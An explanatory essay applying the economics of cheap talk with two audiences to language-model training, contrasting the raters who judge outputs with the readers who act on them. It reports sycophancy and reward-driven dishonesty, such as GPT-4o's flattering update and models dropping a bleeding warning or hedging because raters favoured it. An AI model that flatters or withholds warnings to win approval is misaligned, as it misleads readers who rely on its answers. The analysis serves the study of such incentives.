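# Cheap talk to two audiences: when the people who judge AI outputs are not the people who read them

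## Who judges a model's outputs and who reads them

A large language model is a program that writes text, and its developers shape what it writes by asking people to judge samples of its output. Those people are mostly not the ones who will read the text later. Suppose a contractor is comparing two answers to a question about whether a common painkiller is safe to take with a blood thinner. One is short and reassuring. The other is longer, with a warning about bleeding and advice to ask a pharmacist. The contractor picks one and moves on to the next comparison. Months later, a patient who takes a blood thinner asks a similar question, gets the kind of answer the contractor picked, and acts on it.

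A judge is anyone whose approval or instructions shape a model's outputs, as the contractor's do. A reader is anyone who forms beliefs from an output or acts on it, as the patient does. In 1989 the economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons modelled a speaker who faces two audiences and showed that the presence of one can make the speaker more or less honest toward the other.

### From a judgment to a behaviour

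Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way the contractor's judgments shape what the patient reads. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that produced OpenAI's InstructGPT. The researchers started from GPT-3, which only predicted the next word of internet text, and hired about 40 contractors.

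1. The contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This set held about 13,000 prompts.
2. The contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, over about 33,000 prompts. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which predicts the answer a contractor would prefer.
3. The model wrote fresh answers to about 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The reward model scored each answer, and a learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely.

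No person looks at the individual answers in step 3. The reward model scores them in place of the contractors, applying the contractors' usual preferences to prompts they never saw.

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) sets out the standard mathematics. The reward model gives each answer $y$ a score $r(y)$ and models the probability that a rater prefers $y$ to $y'$ as $\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))$, where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. Training then shifts the language model toward high-scoring answers while keeping it close to the original. In the ideal case, the trained model gives each answer its original probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r(y)}$, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. The larger $\beta$ is, the more strongly training favors high scores.

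In the painkiller example, suppose the original model gives the reassuring answer half the time, and 60% of raters prefer it to the warning. Training multiplies the odds of a reassuring answer by $(0.6/0.4)^\beta$. With $\beta = 1$ the model reassures 60% of patients, with $\beta = 5$ it reassures 88%, and with $\beta = 10$ it reassures 98%. A modest majority among raters can therefore lead to nearly all patients reading the same answer. The effect is smaller when the original model already strongly favors one answer. If it had reassured only 1% of patients, $\beta = 5$ would raise that to about 7%. Real training only approximates the formula, but the formula gets the direction of the change right.

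Some newer methods drop the reward model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) gives the example of direct preference optimization, which trains on the comparisons themselves, so the raters' preferences still guide training.

The other way to shape outputs, which requires no training, is to write a system prompt, a block of instructions that the model receives before the conversation, usually out of the user's sight. It takes effect at once. In April 2025 OpenAI found that an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, had made it flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff changed the system prompt late on a Sunday night to limit the damage, then began restoring the older model on Monday, which took about 24 hours. Businesses that build products on a model, known as operators, also write system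 prompts, which can include commercial instructions.

### The judges in 2022 and the judges now

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they had aligned their model to three groups. The first was the contractors who ranked its answers, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, who were doing a paid job and agreed with one another about 73% of the time. The second was the researchers themselves, who wrote the labelling instructions and settled edge cases in a shared chat room. The third, indirectly, was OpenAI's customers, whose prompts made up most of the training data. The paper points out that a customer may want a model that keeps people on a platform for as long as possible, which those people may not want. It also notes that the contractors could not see the context in which anyone would read the answers they ranked.

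*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) credits annotators with "enormous power to control how the AI behaves", but whoever writes their guidelines holds much of that power. InstructGPT is a small example. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball directly at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that this happened partly because they had told the contractors to reward epistemic humility, so the contractors rewarded hedging and the reward model learned to do the same.

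In 2022, OpenAI's customers supplied prompts and its contractors judged the outputs. By 2025, OpenAI was combining several reward signals for whether an answer was correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's published rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. The GPT-4o update that April added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, so some readers now judge outputs too. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI's account doesn't give the signals' weights, so outsiders can't tell whose approval counts most.

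AI companies still use paid raters. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 (a report on safety and testing released with the model), Anthropic says that crowd workers help improve its models through "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". It also says that post-training aims at the values in a written constitution, so here too a document sets the aims that the workers' judgments serve. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) adds that users' chats may be used in training if the users click a feedback button or otherwise consent. In an undated document on privacy, OpenAI lists similar sources of human feedback: AI trainers, red teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults), employees, and users whose settings allow it.

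Domain experts now help train models, as contractors do. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the company worked with "experienced professionals" to create data that represents real knowledge work. Creating examples differs from grading answers, but both are used to teach the model what a good answer looks like.

Models are also taking over some of the supervision. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that Astra is the first OpenAI model to have other models play a significant role in supervising its training. Supervision could mean several things besides grading. In a weaker sense, models were grading answers even before InstructGPT, because a reward model is a model that grades.

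*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent account of how these judges are used together. It describes 15 generations of a Meta model that plays characters for users of Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Trained annotators see the character's description and the conversation so far, and rank pairs of replies by how engaging they are. Their rankings supply the main reward. Meta also trained small models to predict users' reactions, found those reactions noisy, and ended up using two of them (whether the user keeps chatting, and whether the user gives a thumbs-up) to help choose training examples. The annotators know more about the setting than the InstructGPT contractors did, and they also answer a different question.

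### Where judges and readers part ways

A conscientious judge can still want something different from what the reader wants. A contractor with a queue to get through has to spend time checking a claim about drug interactions, while the patient gets the benefit. The contractor also wants to keep the job, which means giving the ratings expected by the guidelines' writers. OpenAI chose its 2022 contractors partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. The contractor may also not know the pharmacology. Ouyang and colleagues generally told contractors to skip items beyond their expertise, but some contractors used a translation service to judge simple instructions in languages they could not speak. Professional raters would narrow this gap in knowledge in their own fields.

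The company that employs the judges has its own interests. Meta set out to raise engagement, and its best models increased the depth of users' engagement by up to 19.4% in week-long tests. That may suit users who want entertainment, but ranking replies by engagement does not separate true replies from false ones, because both can be engaging.

The plainest difference is that a contractor who rates an answer about medication doesn't take the tablet, so if the answer is wrong, someone else is harmed. A user who clicks thumbs-up is closer to the consequences, but clicks while reading the answer, before the tablet has had any effect.

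Judges also don't always have a settled view of what they want. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) tested this on two sets of human ratings. Removing the most inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. Some of what a model learns from judges may therefore not reflect any real preference.

This doesn't mean that judges and readers are usually opposed. The judgments of InstructGPT's contractors helped readers a good deal. On tasks where the answer should contain only information from the supplied text, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. The harder problem is to tell when the outputs judges approve of also help readers.

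### Cheap talk with one listener

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for messages that are free to send, bind nobody and cannot be verified by the receiver. The simplest useful example has one sender and one receiver.

An adviser (the sender) knows whether a tablet is safe or harmful for a particular patient (the receiver). That fact is the state, and the patient thinks both possibilities are equally likely. The adviser sends the message "safe" or "harmful", and the patient then decides whether to take the tablet. The numbers below are the patient's payoffs.

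| State | Patient takes the tablet | Patient leaves it |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0 |
| Harmful | −3 | 0 |

Suppose first that the adviser cares only about the patient, so both have the same payoffs. If the adviser tells the truth and the patient believes it, neither has a reason to change. The adviser would lose 3 by calling a harmful tablet safe and 1 by calling a safe tablet harmful. This is a separating equilibrium, a stable outcome in which the message reveals the true state and the receiver believes it.

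Now suppose the adviser earns a commission of 1 whenever the patient takes the tablet. If the patient believed the message, the adviser would say "safe" every time. The patient can work this out, so she learns nothing from the message. At even odds, taking the tablet is worth $\tfrac{1}{2}(1) + \tfrac{1}{2}(-3) = -1$ to her, so she doesn't take it. This is a pooling equilibrium, in which the message carries no information and the receiver ignores it. The adviser earns nothing. If honesty could be guaranteed, the adviser would earn the commission half the time and the patient would be better off too.

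Shared interests make honest talk possible but not certain. If the patient ignores everything the caring adviser says, the adviser has no reason to choose words carefully, and the patient is then right to ignore them. Such a pooling equilibrium exists in every cheap-talk game.

A model's answer about a painkiller fits the definition of cheap talk fairly well. The model can produce "safe" as easily as "harmful", the answer commits nobody to anything, and the patient cannot check it as she reads. Outputs that a reader can check fit badly, such as a program that can be run against tests or a proof that can be put through a checker. Shapira and colleagues treat training on that kind of check separately from training on people's preferences.

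We can treat the model as the sender without assuming it wants anything, because training favours answers that score well, and the score plays the role of the adviser's payoff. The analogy is imperfect in two ways. The adviser knows the state, while a model may lack the information. The adviser's payoff also depends on what the patient does, whereas the model's score comes from the judge. The patient's reaction matters only if it is fed back into training, for instance as a thumbs-down.

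### Honesty as what a reader can learn

Cheap talk suggests a working definition of honesty that doesn't depend on intentions. An output is honest toward a reader to the extent that it lets that reader learn the truth. The patient, who starts at even odds, becomes certain of the truth in the separating equilibrium but stays at even odds in the pooling equilibrium.

This definition requires more than avoiding false statements. When Ouyang and colleagues tested InstructGPT on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to lead models to repeat common errors, they counted truthful answers separately from answers that were both truthful and informative. The distinction mattered because one version of the prompt told the model to say "I have no comment" when unsure of the answer, and the model then tended to be truthful but uninformative. A patient who asked about her tablet would learn nothing about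 it from that reply, even though the reply contains nothing false.

Under the definition, an innocent error also counts the same as a self-serving one. If a model repeats a reassuring falsehood because raters liked it, the patient is no better informed than if the adviser on commission had said it. She may be worse off than in the pooling equilibrium, where the patient knows about the commission and discounts the message. A patient using a model seldom knows who judged it or what they were rewarding, so she may confidently believe a false answer.

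Whether an output is honest in this sense depends on who reads it. A pharmacist who reads the short, reassuring answer may notice that the warning is missing and lose nothing, but the patient has no way to notice.

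## The two-audience model and its five cases

Suppose a hospital now reads the report that the adviser on commission gives the patient, and uses it to decide whether to stock the tablet. The adviser also works for the hospital and gains 2 whenever it decides correctly. If he calls a harmful tablet safe, he earns his commission of 1 but loses the 2, so he tells the truth. The patient, who could learn nothing from him in private, can now believe him. If a correct decision by the hospital were worth only 0.5 to him, he would lie, and the hospital could no longer believe him, even though he was honest with it in private.

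In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) worked out when a second audience helps and when it hurts. They started from everyday puzzles, such as why weddings are public and letters of recommendation are private, and built the simplest model that could explain them.

### How the model works

The sender knows which of two states is true, $s_1$ or $s_2$. The two receivers, Q and R, know only that $s_1$ has probability $\pi$. After hearing the sender, Q chooses between actions $q_1$ and $q_2$, and R chooses between $r_1$ and $r_2$. The right actions are $q_1$ and $r_1$ in state $s_1$, and $q_2$ and $r_2$ in state $s_2$. For the right action, Q earns $x_1$ in state $s_1$ and $x_2$ in state $s_2$, and R earns $y_1$ and $y_2$. These payoffs are all positive and a wrong action earns 0, so both receivers want to know the state.

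If receiver Q learns nothing, Q picks $q_1$ when $\pi x_1$ is larger than $(1-\pi)x_2$, and otherwise picks $q_2$, as the patient did when she left the tablet alone.

The sender's payoff is the sum of a part that depends on Q's action and a part that depends on R's.

| Action | Sender's payoff in $s_1$ | Sender's payoff in $s_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Q takes $q_1$ | $v_1$ | 0 |
| Q takes $q_2$ | 0 | $v_2$ |
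| R takes $r_1$ | $w_1$ | 0 |
| R takes $r_2$ | 0 | $w_2$ |

The zeros are only a convenience, because a sender's decision whether to lie depends only on the difference between his payoff when the receiver acts rightly and his payoff when she acts wrongly. So $v_1$ is what he gains in state $s_1$ if Q believes the truth instead of a lie. If $v_1$ is negative, he would rather mislead her. With "safe" as $s_1$ and "harmful" as $s_2$, the adviser's payoffs are $(1, -1)$ with the patient and $(2, 2)$ with the hospital.

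Everyone knows these payoffs, so a receiver can use them to judge whether to believe a message. Farrell and Gibbons leave out reputation, which might keep a sender honest even when lying would benefit him in the short term. They also assume that neither receiver's action affects the other's payoff.

The message itself must cost nothing, and the paper describes a two-audience case that fails this condition. During the inflation of the 1970s, many firms puzzled economists by keeping an accounting method that showed higher profits and so probably raised their tax bills. Both the tax authority and the stock market see reported profits, and firms like investors to think that profits are high. But the tax bill depends on the reported figure itself, whatever the tax authority believes, so the report isn't cheap talk.

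To find out when honesty is possible, suppose Q believes whatever the sender tells her in private. The truth then earns him $v_1$ in state $s_1$ and $v_2$ in state $s_2$, while a lie earns 0 in either state. If $v_1$ and $v_2$ are both at least zero, he has no reason to lie, and Q is right to believe him. Private honesty with R likewise requires $w_1$ and $w_2$ to be at least zero.

In public, one message reaches both receivers, so the sender cannot tell Q the truth while lying to R. The truth earns him $v_1 + w_1$ in state $s_1$ and $v_2 + w_2$ in state $s_2$, while a lie earns 0 in both. Public honesty is therefore possible exactly when

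$$v_1 + w_1 \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad v_2 + w_2 \ge 0.$$

If only one of these conditions fails, the sender would give the same message in both states, as the adviser on commission did. If both fail, the sender would always want to mislead. A receiver who knew this could take every message to mean its opposite, but then the sender would start telling the truth, so no way of interpreting the messages would stay reliable.

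### Five cases

Farrell and Gibbons's Proposition 1 says that if the sender would be honest with each receiver in private, he would also be honest in public. Honesty in private requires all four payoffs to be at least zero, which makes both sums at least zero. The reverse doesn't hold, because a sum can be positive when one of its parts is negative. With payoffs of $(-10, 20)$ from Q and $(20, -10)$ from R, the sender would be honest with neither in private. In public the sums are $(10, 10)$, so he would be honest with both.

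Each of three settings (private with Q, private with R, public) either allows honesty or doesn't, which makes eight combinations. Proposition 1 rules out the combination where honesty is possible with each receiver in private but not in public. The remaining seven include two pairs that differ only in swapping Q and R, which leaves five distinct cases.

| Case | Private with Q | Private with R | Public |
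|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | Honest | Honest | Honest |
| One-sided discipline | Honest | Not honest | Honest |
| Subversion | Honest | Not honest | Not honest |
| Mutual discipline | Not honest | Not honest | Honest |
| No communication | Not honest | Not honest | Not honest |

In both one-sided discipline and subversion, the sender would be honest in private with Q but not with R. Which case arises depends on how much he has at stake with each. In Farrell and Gibbons's example, a firm knows how well it is doing, but investors and a rival do not. The firm always wants to discourage the rival from entering its market, so the rival learns nothing from it in private. Investors, by assumption, can believe what it tells them in private. When the firm speaks to both in public, the rival can believe it too if the firm cares more about raising capital than about keeping the rival out.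 If the firm cares more about keeping the rival out, neither audience can believe it.

The adviser's gain from telling the truth has to cover his loss in each state separately. Suppose he gained 100 whenever the hospital correctly stocked a safe tablet, but only 0.5 whenever it correctly rejected a harmful one. He would care far more about the hospital than about the patient's commission, but he would still call harmful tablets safe, because telling the truth about them would lose him 1 and gain him only 0.5.

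Letters of recommendation illustrate subversion. A writer may be frank with an employer but less frank if the candidate will read the letter. In *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, a master's thesis that extends the model, McLean (2008) explains that the writer wants to protect his reputation with the employer but doesn't want to offend the candidate. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that summit meetings are similar. If heads of state had to negotiate entirely in public, each might try to please the audience at home and say nothing of substance to the other.

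Their example of mutual discipline is a firm that talks to the agencies that rate its bonds and to its workers' union. The firm would tell the agencies that profits are high to get a high rating, and tell the union that profits are low to limit wage demands, so neither audience could believe the firm in private. In public, a claim that impresses the agencies also encourages the union to ask for more, so the firm may do best by telling the truth.

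Opposite temptations don't always cancel. Suppose a good rating is worth 10 to the firm and low wage demands are worth 20, whether profits are high or low. When profits are high, the firm gains 10 from the agencies by telling the truth but loses 20 with the union, so it would claim that profits are low. The same problem arises whenever the two stakes are unequal and don't change with profits. Mutual discipline works if a profitable firm cares more about its rating and an unprofitable firm cares more about wages. With payoffs of $(20, -10)$ from the agencies and $(-10, 20)$ from the union, the firm gains a net 10 by telling the truth in either state.

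Mutual discipline also requires the two relationships to fail in different states. If the sender wanted to mislead both Q and R in state $s_1$, then $v_1$ and $w_1$ would both be negative, and so would their sum. Farrell and Gibbons's politician meets this requirement. He wants votes from both liberals and conservatives, so in private he would claim to side with whichever group he was addressing. He is tempted to mislead the conservatives when he is a liberal, and the liberals when he is a conservative.

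Small changes in a sender's payoffs can move him from one case to another. Suppose his payoffs from Q are $(10, 10)$. If his payoffs from R are $(5, 5)$, there is full communication. At $(-5, -5)$, he would lie to R in private but not in public, which is one-sided discipline. At $(-15, -15)$, he would be honest with Q in private but not when R is also listening, which is subversion.

These conditions establish only that honesty is possible, because a pooling equilibrium also always exists. Farrell and Gibbons argue that pooling usually wouldn't last when an honest equilibrium is available. In the single-receiver version, suppose the receiver ignores the sender and, without information, acts as if the state were $s_1$. When the state is $s_2$, the sender could point out that he gains from convincing her it is $s_2$ only if that is true. She would have little reason to doubt him. He also loses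 nothing by being believed, since he can still induce the action she would have taken uninformed. With two receivers, the same argument holds if both would act on the same state when uninformed. Otherwise, the sender may prefer to leave them uninformed.

### The five cases in a laboratory

*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov, 2010) reports the first laboratory test of the model, with 48 Princeton students. In each round a computer tossed a fair coin and showed the result to the sender, who sent the message "Heads" or "Tails". The receivers saw only the message and chose between two actions. The students played 18 rounds in pairs and then 20 rounds in groups of three, where the sender had to give both receivers the same message. The computer reshuffled groups and roles every round, so players had little chance to build reputations. Students earned a dollar for every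 25 points.

Each three-person game combined two of the pair games, so the researchers could compare the same relationship with and without another audience. The students' screens showed no negative payoffs, but each $v$ in the model is the sender's payoff when the receiver acted correctly minus his payoff when she acted incorrectly. In one pair game, when the coin showed heads, the sender earned 0 if the receiver acted correctly and 10 if she didn't, so $v_1 = -10$. When it showed tails, he earned 30 if she acted correctly and 10 if she didn't, so $v_2 = 20$.

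The table gives the sender's payoffs in this form and what the students did in groups of three. A receiver "followed" the message if she took the action that would be best if the message were true.

| Case | Payoffs from Q | Payoffs from R | Sum | Sender truthful | Q followed | R followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full communication | (10, 10) | (25, 25) | (35, 35) | 100% | 98% | 97% |
| One-sided discipline | (25, 25) | (−15, −15) | (10, 10) | 92% | 97% | 17% |
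| Mutual discipline | (−10, 20) | (20, −10) | (10, 10) | 94% | 95% | 92% |
| Subversion | (10, 10) | (−15, −15) | (−5, −5) | 80% | 22% | 69% |
| No communication | (−15, −15) | (−20, −20) | (−35, −35) | 56% | 55% | 70% |

In theory, the sender should always tell the truth in the top three games. In the bottom two, his message should match the coin half the time, as it would if he always said "Heads".

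The most striking result came from mutual discipline. Senders told the truth 43% and 63% of the time in the two pair games, but 94% of the time when they sent one public message to both receivers. The two pair games were mirror images, so their rates should have been the same. Battaglini and Makarov suspect that some hurried students checked only the payoffs for heads. In all ten comparisons between a pair game and a three-person game that contained it, the change in senders' truthfulness matched what the model implies, whether that was a rise, a fall or about the same level.

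Subversion was much weaker than the model implies. Senders told Q the truth 97% of the time in private and 80% of the time when R was present, where the model predicts 50%. This may be partly because people dislike lying. Senders also told the truth more often than expected in the two pair games where they always gained by misleading the receiver (72% and 63% of the time). The temptation to lie was also small, since a lie that fooled both receivers earned 5 points, or 20 cents. Senders told the truth 56% of the time in the no-communication game, where such a lie earned $1.40.

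The sender's conflict with R is identical in the games for one-sided discipline and subversion. Only his stake with Q changes, from 25 to 10. In theory, that is enough to take him from complete honesty to none. In the laboratory, truthfulness fell by 12.5 percentage points, so behavior seemed to change more gradually than the model predicts.

### Receivers who misread the other audience

The receivers' behaviour fitted the model less well. Under one-sided discipline, senders told the truth 92% of the time because they had more to gain from Q than to lose with R, yet R followed the message only 17% of the time. A correct action was worth 15 points to her. She would have averaged nearly 14 points a round by believing every message and 7.5 by tossing a coin, but at the rates in the table she earned about 3.

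Battaglini and Makarov suggest that R looked at her own conflict with the sender and ignored Q. In a regression, they also found that receivers made more mistakes when their own relationship with the sender, taken alone, implied a different answer from the game as a whole, so receivers seem to have given too little weight to the other audience.

I don't think that explains a figure as low as 17%. A receiver who treated the game as private should have followed the message about 56% of the time, as receivers did in private, and one who ignored it would have matched it about half the time by chance. R usually did the opposite of what the message supported, as if she was confident that it was a lie. Under subversion, where her conflict with the sender was exactly the same, she followed it 69% of the time. The sender's stake with Q therefore seems to have affected R, but in the wrong direction.

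Q's behaviour under subversion supports the same view. She followed the message 97% of the time in private but only 22% of the time with R present, although it was still true 80% of the time. She had evidently noticed the other audience and overreacted. The safer conclusion is that receivers were bad at working out how another audience changes a sender's incentives, and that ignoring that audience was one of their mistakes.

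Receivers could also be too trusting. In the two pair games where the sender had a reason to lie in only one state, receivers followed the message 81% and 85% of the time, although it was true only 43% and 63% of the time. Battaglini and Makarov think a conflict of interest in one state is harder to spot than a conflict in both.

Under one-sided discipline, the message was honest toward R by the working definition, because it let her learn the truth, but she still ended up worse off than if she had guessed. R also knew what the sender stood to gain from each receiver, which a patient reading a language model's answer seldom knows.

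In groups of three, the students made fewer mistakes as the rounds went on, and improved fastest in the games that receivers found hardest. Battaglini and Makarov found no significant learning in the pair games, where there were fewer mistakes to correct. For R, the hard games were one-sided discipline and mutual discipline, where judging the sender by her own conflict with him would mislead her about whether to believe him. In the fitted trend for those two games combined, the mistake rate falls from about 60% to a little over a quarter. But the students saw a summary after every round with the coin, the message and their own payoff, while people who act on advice outside a laboratory often never find out whether it was true.

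A later experiment, reported in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Drugov, Hernán-González and colleagues, 2013), also compared public with private messages but found less discipline, with an effect "much weaker than predicted by the theory". The researchers analysed their participants with a level-k model, which sorts people by how many steps of "he thinks that I think" reasoning they use. The same people reasoned fewer steps when communication was public. To the researchers' surprise, people reasoned more steps when they communicated privately with two receivers than with one. So the shared message, rather than the extra receiver alone, seems to cause the difficulty.

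Together, the experiments support the direction of the disciplining effect better than its size. They also support the model's account of senders better than its account of receivers, who have to work out the sender's incentives toward the other audience before they can benefit from his honesty.

### When one receiver's choice affects the other

In the model, Q and R can each ignore what the other does. Li and Peeters (2016), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Strategically Interacting Audiences*, removed that assumption in an experiment with 216 students. The sender played a firm that knew whether its market was small, medium or large, and the receivers played two firms deciding whether to enter. A small market had room for neither receiver, a large market for both, and a medium market for only one, so each receiver had to guess what the other would do.

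The sender always wanted to keep both receivers out, so he should have claimed that the market was small whatever its size, and they should have ignored him. But the messages carried some information. Senders announced a large market 19% of the time when it was large and 10% of the time when it wasn't. The three sizes were equally likely, so hearing "large" raised the chance of a large market from a third to about a half.

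Receivers noticed this and entered more often when they heard that the market was larger. Even so, the number of firms that entered was efficient only 34% of the time, compared with 32% when the sender couldn't send a message and 80% when the receivers knew the market's size. Li and Peeters suggest that the receivers were too cautious. The receivers learned something about the market from the messages, but this didn't help them decide which of them should enter, and their average payoffs barely changed.

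The theory changes more when the receivers decide jointly. In *Going Public*, Du, Li and Xu (2026) study someone who investigates a project, decides whether to propose it, and then needs a certain number of committee members to accept. She might be the chair of a company board with a private view of how risky a business plan is. Du and colleagues prove that she can use a public message to reach any outcome she could reach with private ones. In Farrell and Gibbons's model, the receivers act separately, and either public or private messages can work better.

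The result follows from the proposer's incentives. Once she has decided to propose the project, she wants every member to accept it. In private she would tell each member whatever was most likely to persuade him, so her message would tell him nothing beyond that she had proposed the project. There is therefore no honest private communication for a public audience to undermine.

A public message can even work better than private ones. In a version of the model where payoffs are linear in the state, Du and colleagues find that this happens only if two members each share some of the proposer's interests but conflict with each other. The proposer can win one member's trust by siding with that member publicly, because in private she could claim to side with both.

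### More than two states

With only two states, a message reveals everything or nothing. Farrell and Gibbons point out that with three, the sender can reveal whether one particular state is true without distinguishing between the other two. He might tell Q everything in private and R nothing, but reveal only this partial information when both are listening. R then learns more than she would have in private because Q's presence disciplines the sender, and Q learns less because R's presence subverts his communication with Q. Farrell and Gibbons conclude that discipline and subversion are extremes of a single phenomenon.

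McLean works out the three-state version, in which each receiver has three actions. In one example from the thesis, the firm that faces investors and a rival can be strong, middling or weak. When it speaks publicly, a strong firm can credibly identify itself, but neither investors nor the rival can tell a middling firm from a weak one.

With three states, a case can arise that Farrell and Gibbons's two-state model rules out. In this case, which McLean calls mutual subversion, the sender would reveal something to each receiver in private but nothing in public. The thesis describes an organiser who needs two sponsors with opposed political views, and suggests homelessness policy as a real setting. Project 1 would ban homeless people from the city centre, project 2 would direct them to shelters, and project 3 would offer job training. Q favours project 1, accepts project 2 and would try to harm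 the organiser over project 3. R favours project 3, accepts project 2 and would try to stop project 1.

The numbers below are illustrative, with the signs that McLean requires. They show what the organiser gains if a sponsor correctly identifies the project and prepares for it. If she prepares for the wrong project, he gains nothing from her.

| True project | Payoff from Q | Payoff from R | Sum |
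|---|---|---|---|
| 1: city-centre ban | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| 2: shelters | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3: job training | −3 | 1 | −2 |

When the organiser talks privately with Q, he tells her if the project is project 1 and otherwise stays vague. If Q responds to vagueness by preparing for project 2, he gains 1 when the project is shelters and avoids losing 3 when it is job training. He has no reason to change what he tells her, and she learns whether the project is the one she favours. In private with R, he does the same with project 3.

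When both sponsors are listening, the organiser won't announce project 1 or project 3, because he would lose 2 by telling the truth and nothing by staying vague. He might still try to reveal project 2, which both sponsors accept, but they would then infer from a vague message that the project was 1 or 3. If at least one sponsor responded by preparing to fight the project she opposes, he would lose 2 or more in at least one of those two states, and would do better there to announce project 2 falsely. In that case the sponsors can't believe the announcement, so they learn nothing.

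Proposition 1 still holds for complete honesty. If the organiser would tell each sponsor everything in private, he would also tell them everything together. Partial honesty carries over to a public setting less reliably, but McLean proves that it does if the sender would reveal the same state to both receivers in private.

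## When the judges' interests settle honesty toward everyone

In the two-audience game, the sender adds up his gains from the two receivers. A developer who trains a language model can decide how much the judges' and readers' reactions each count, as OpenAI did when it added users' clicks to its reward signals. If readers' reactions don't count, the judges' interests alone determine how honest the outputs are, but only under conditions that are easy to overlook.

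### A weighted reward

Suppose judges' approval makes up a share $\alpha$ of the reward and readers' reactions make up the remaining $1-\alpha$. Let $v_i$ be how much more approval judges give a true output than a false one in state $s_i$, and let $w_i$ be the same difference in readers' reactions. A true output scores at least as well as a false one in both states when

$$\alpha v_1 + (1-\alpha)w_1 \ge 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \alpha v_2 + (1-\alpha)w_2 \ge 0.$$

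When $\alpha = 0.5$, this is the condition Farrell and Gibbons found for honesty in public, because halving both payoffs doesn't change the sign of their sum.

In the subversion game that the Princeton students played, the payoffs were $v = (10, 10)$ and $w = (-15, -15)$. In either state the condition becomes $10\alpha - 15(1-\alpha) \ge 0$, or $25\alpha \ge 15$, so outputs are honest when $\alpha$ is at least 0.6. The weighted payoff from telling the truth is 2.5 points lower than from lying at equal weights, and 2.5 points higher at $\alpha = 0.7$.

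Few readers want to hear a falsehood whatever the truth is. A patient more plausibly wants to hear that her tablet is safe, which would make $w = (15, -15)$. The threshold is still 0.6, because the judges' and readers' interests conflict only in the harmful state.

The effect of training changes gradually as $\alpha$ crosses the threshold of 0.6. Under the idealized formula for RLHF, training multiplies the odds of a true output by $e^{\beta d}$, where $d$ is the true output's lead in reward. At the threshold the lead is zero, so the odds don't change. With $\beta = 1$, the odds are multiplied by about 12 for a lead of 2.5 and divided by the same factor for a deficit of 2.5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the factor for the same lead or deficit is only about 1.3.

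Putting more weight on the judges doesn't always make outputs more honest. With the mutual-discipline payoffs, $v = (-10, 20)$ and $w = (20, -10)$, honesty requires $\alpha$ to be at most 2/3 in the first state and at least 1/3 in the second, so outputs are honest between those values. At $\alpha = 1$ they are dishonest, because these judges would rather not hear the truth in the first state.

At $\alpha = 1$, $w$ disappears from both conditions, so it makes no difference how much readers prefer the falsehood. The conditions reduce to $v_1 \ge 0$ and $v_2 \ge 0$, the same as those for honesty toward the judges in private.

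### Six premises

The algebra compares the scores of true and false outputs. Six premises are needed to get from there to what a reader can learn.

1. Training rewards what judges approve.
2. Judges approve a claim only when it is true.
3. Judges read the output for what it tells them, not for its effect on somebody else.
4. Readers get the same output that judges would get.
5. Readers' own reactions carry no weight.
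6. Readers understand the output as judges do.

**Conclusion:** outputs are as honest toward readers as toward judges, however far their interests diverge.

Premises 1 and 5 set $\alpha$ to 1. Premises 2 and 3 make $v_1$ and $v_2$ nonnegative, because a judge who wants to learn the state has no use for a false answer. Under premise 4, the reader gets the same words as the judge, and under premise 6, those words carry the same information for both.

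Suppose an investment firm's analysts rate a model's summaries of company accounts and also trade on them. A rival firm reads the same summaries. The analysts would like the rival to be misled, but any summary that misled the rival would mislead them too. If all six premises hold, the summaries are as honest toward the rival as toward the analysts.

The conclusion fails if any one premise does, as the painkiller example shows:

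- **Without premise 1:** contractors prefer the answer with the bleeding warning, but an added bonus for short answers trains the model to drop it.
- **Without premise 2:** a contractor approves a dangerous dose because she can't check it.
- **Without premise 3:** the tablet's manufacturer does the judging, and approves true sentences about fast relief but none about bleeding.
- **Without premise 4:** the model gives the warning in test conversations and omits it in patients' chats.
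- **Without premise 5:** patients' thumbs-down clicks on the warning outweigh the contractors' approval.
- **Without premise 6:** "Avoid NSAIDs" warns a pharmacist, but not a patient who doesn't know that her ibuprofen is an NSAID.

Premise 3 is needed even though premise 2 already requires true claims. The manufacturer approves nothing false, but the patient still doesn't learn about the bleeding.

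The conclusion is also only a comparison. If judges learn little from an output, it promises readers no more.

### Judges as audiences and as principals

A judge is an audience if she scores an output by what she learns from it, and a principal if she scores it by what it makes somebody else believe or do. The hospital was an audience because it read the adviser's report to decide what to stock. Whoever paid the adviser's commission was a principal and did not need to read the report.

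When the judge is a principal, readers' clicks can still carry no weight ($\alpha = 1$). But $v$ now measures what the principal gains if the reader acts on the truth, so the reader's choice affects the reward again, this time through the principal's interests.

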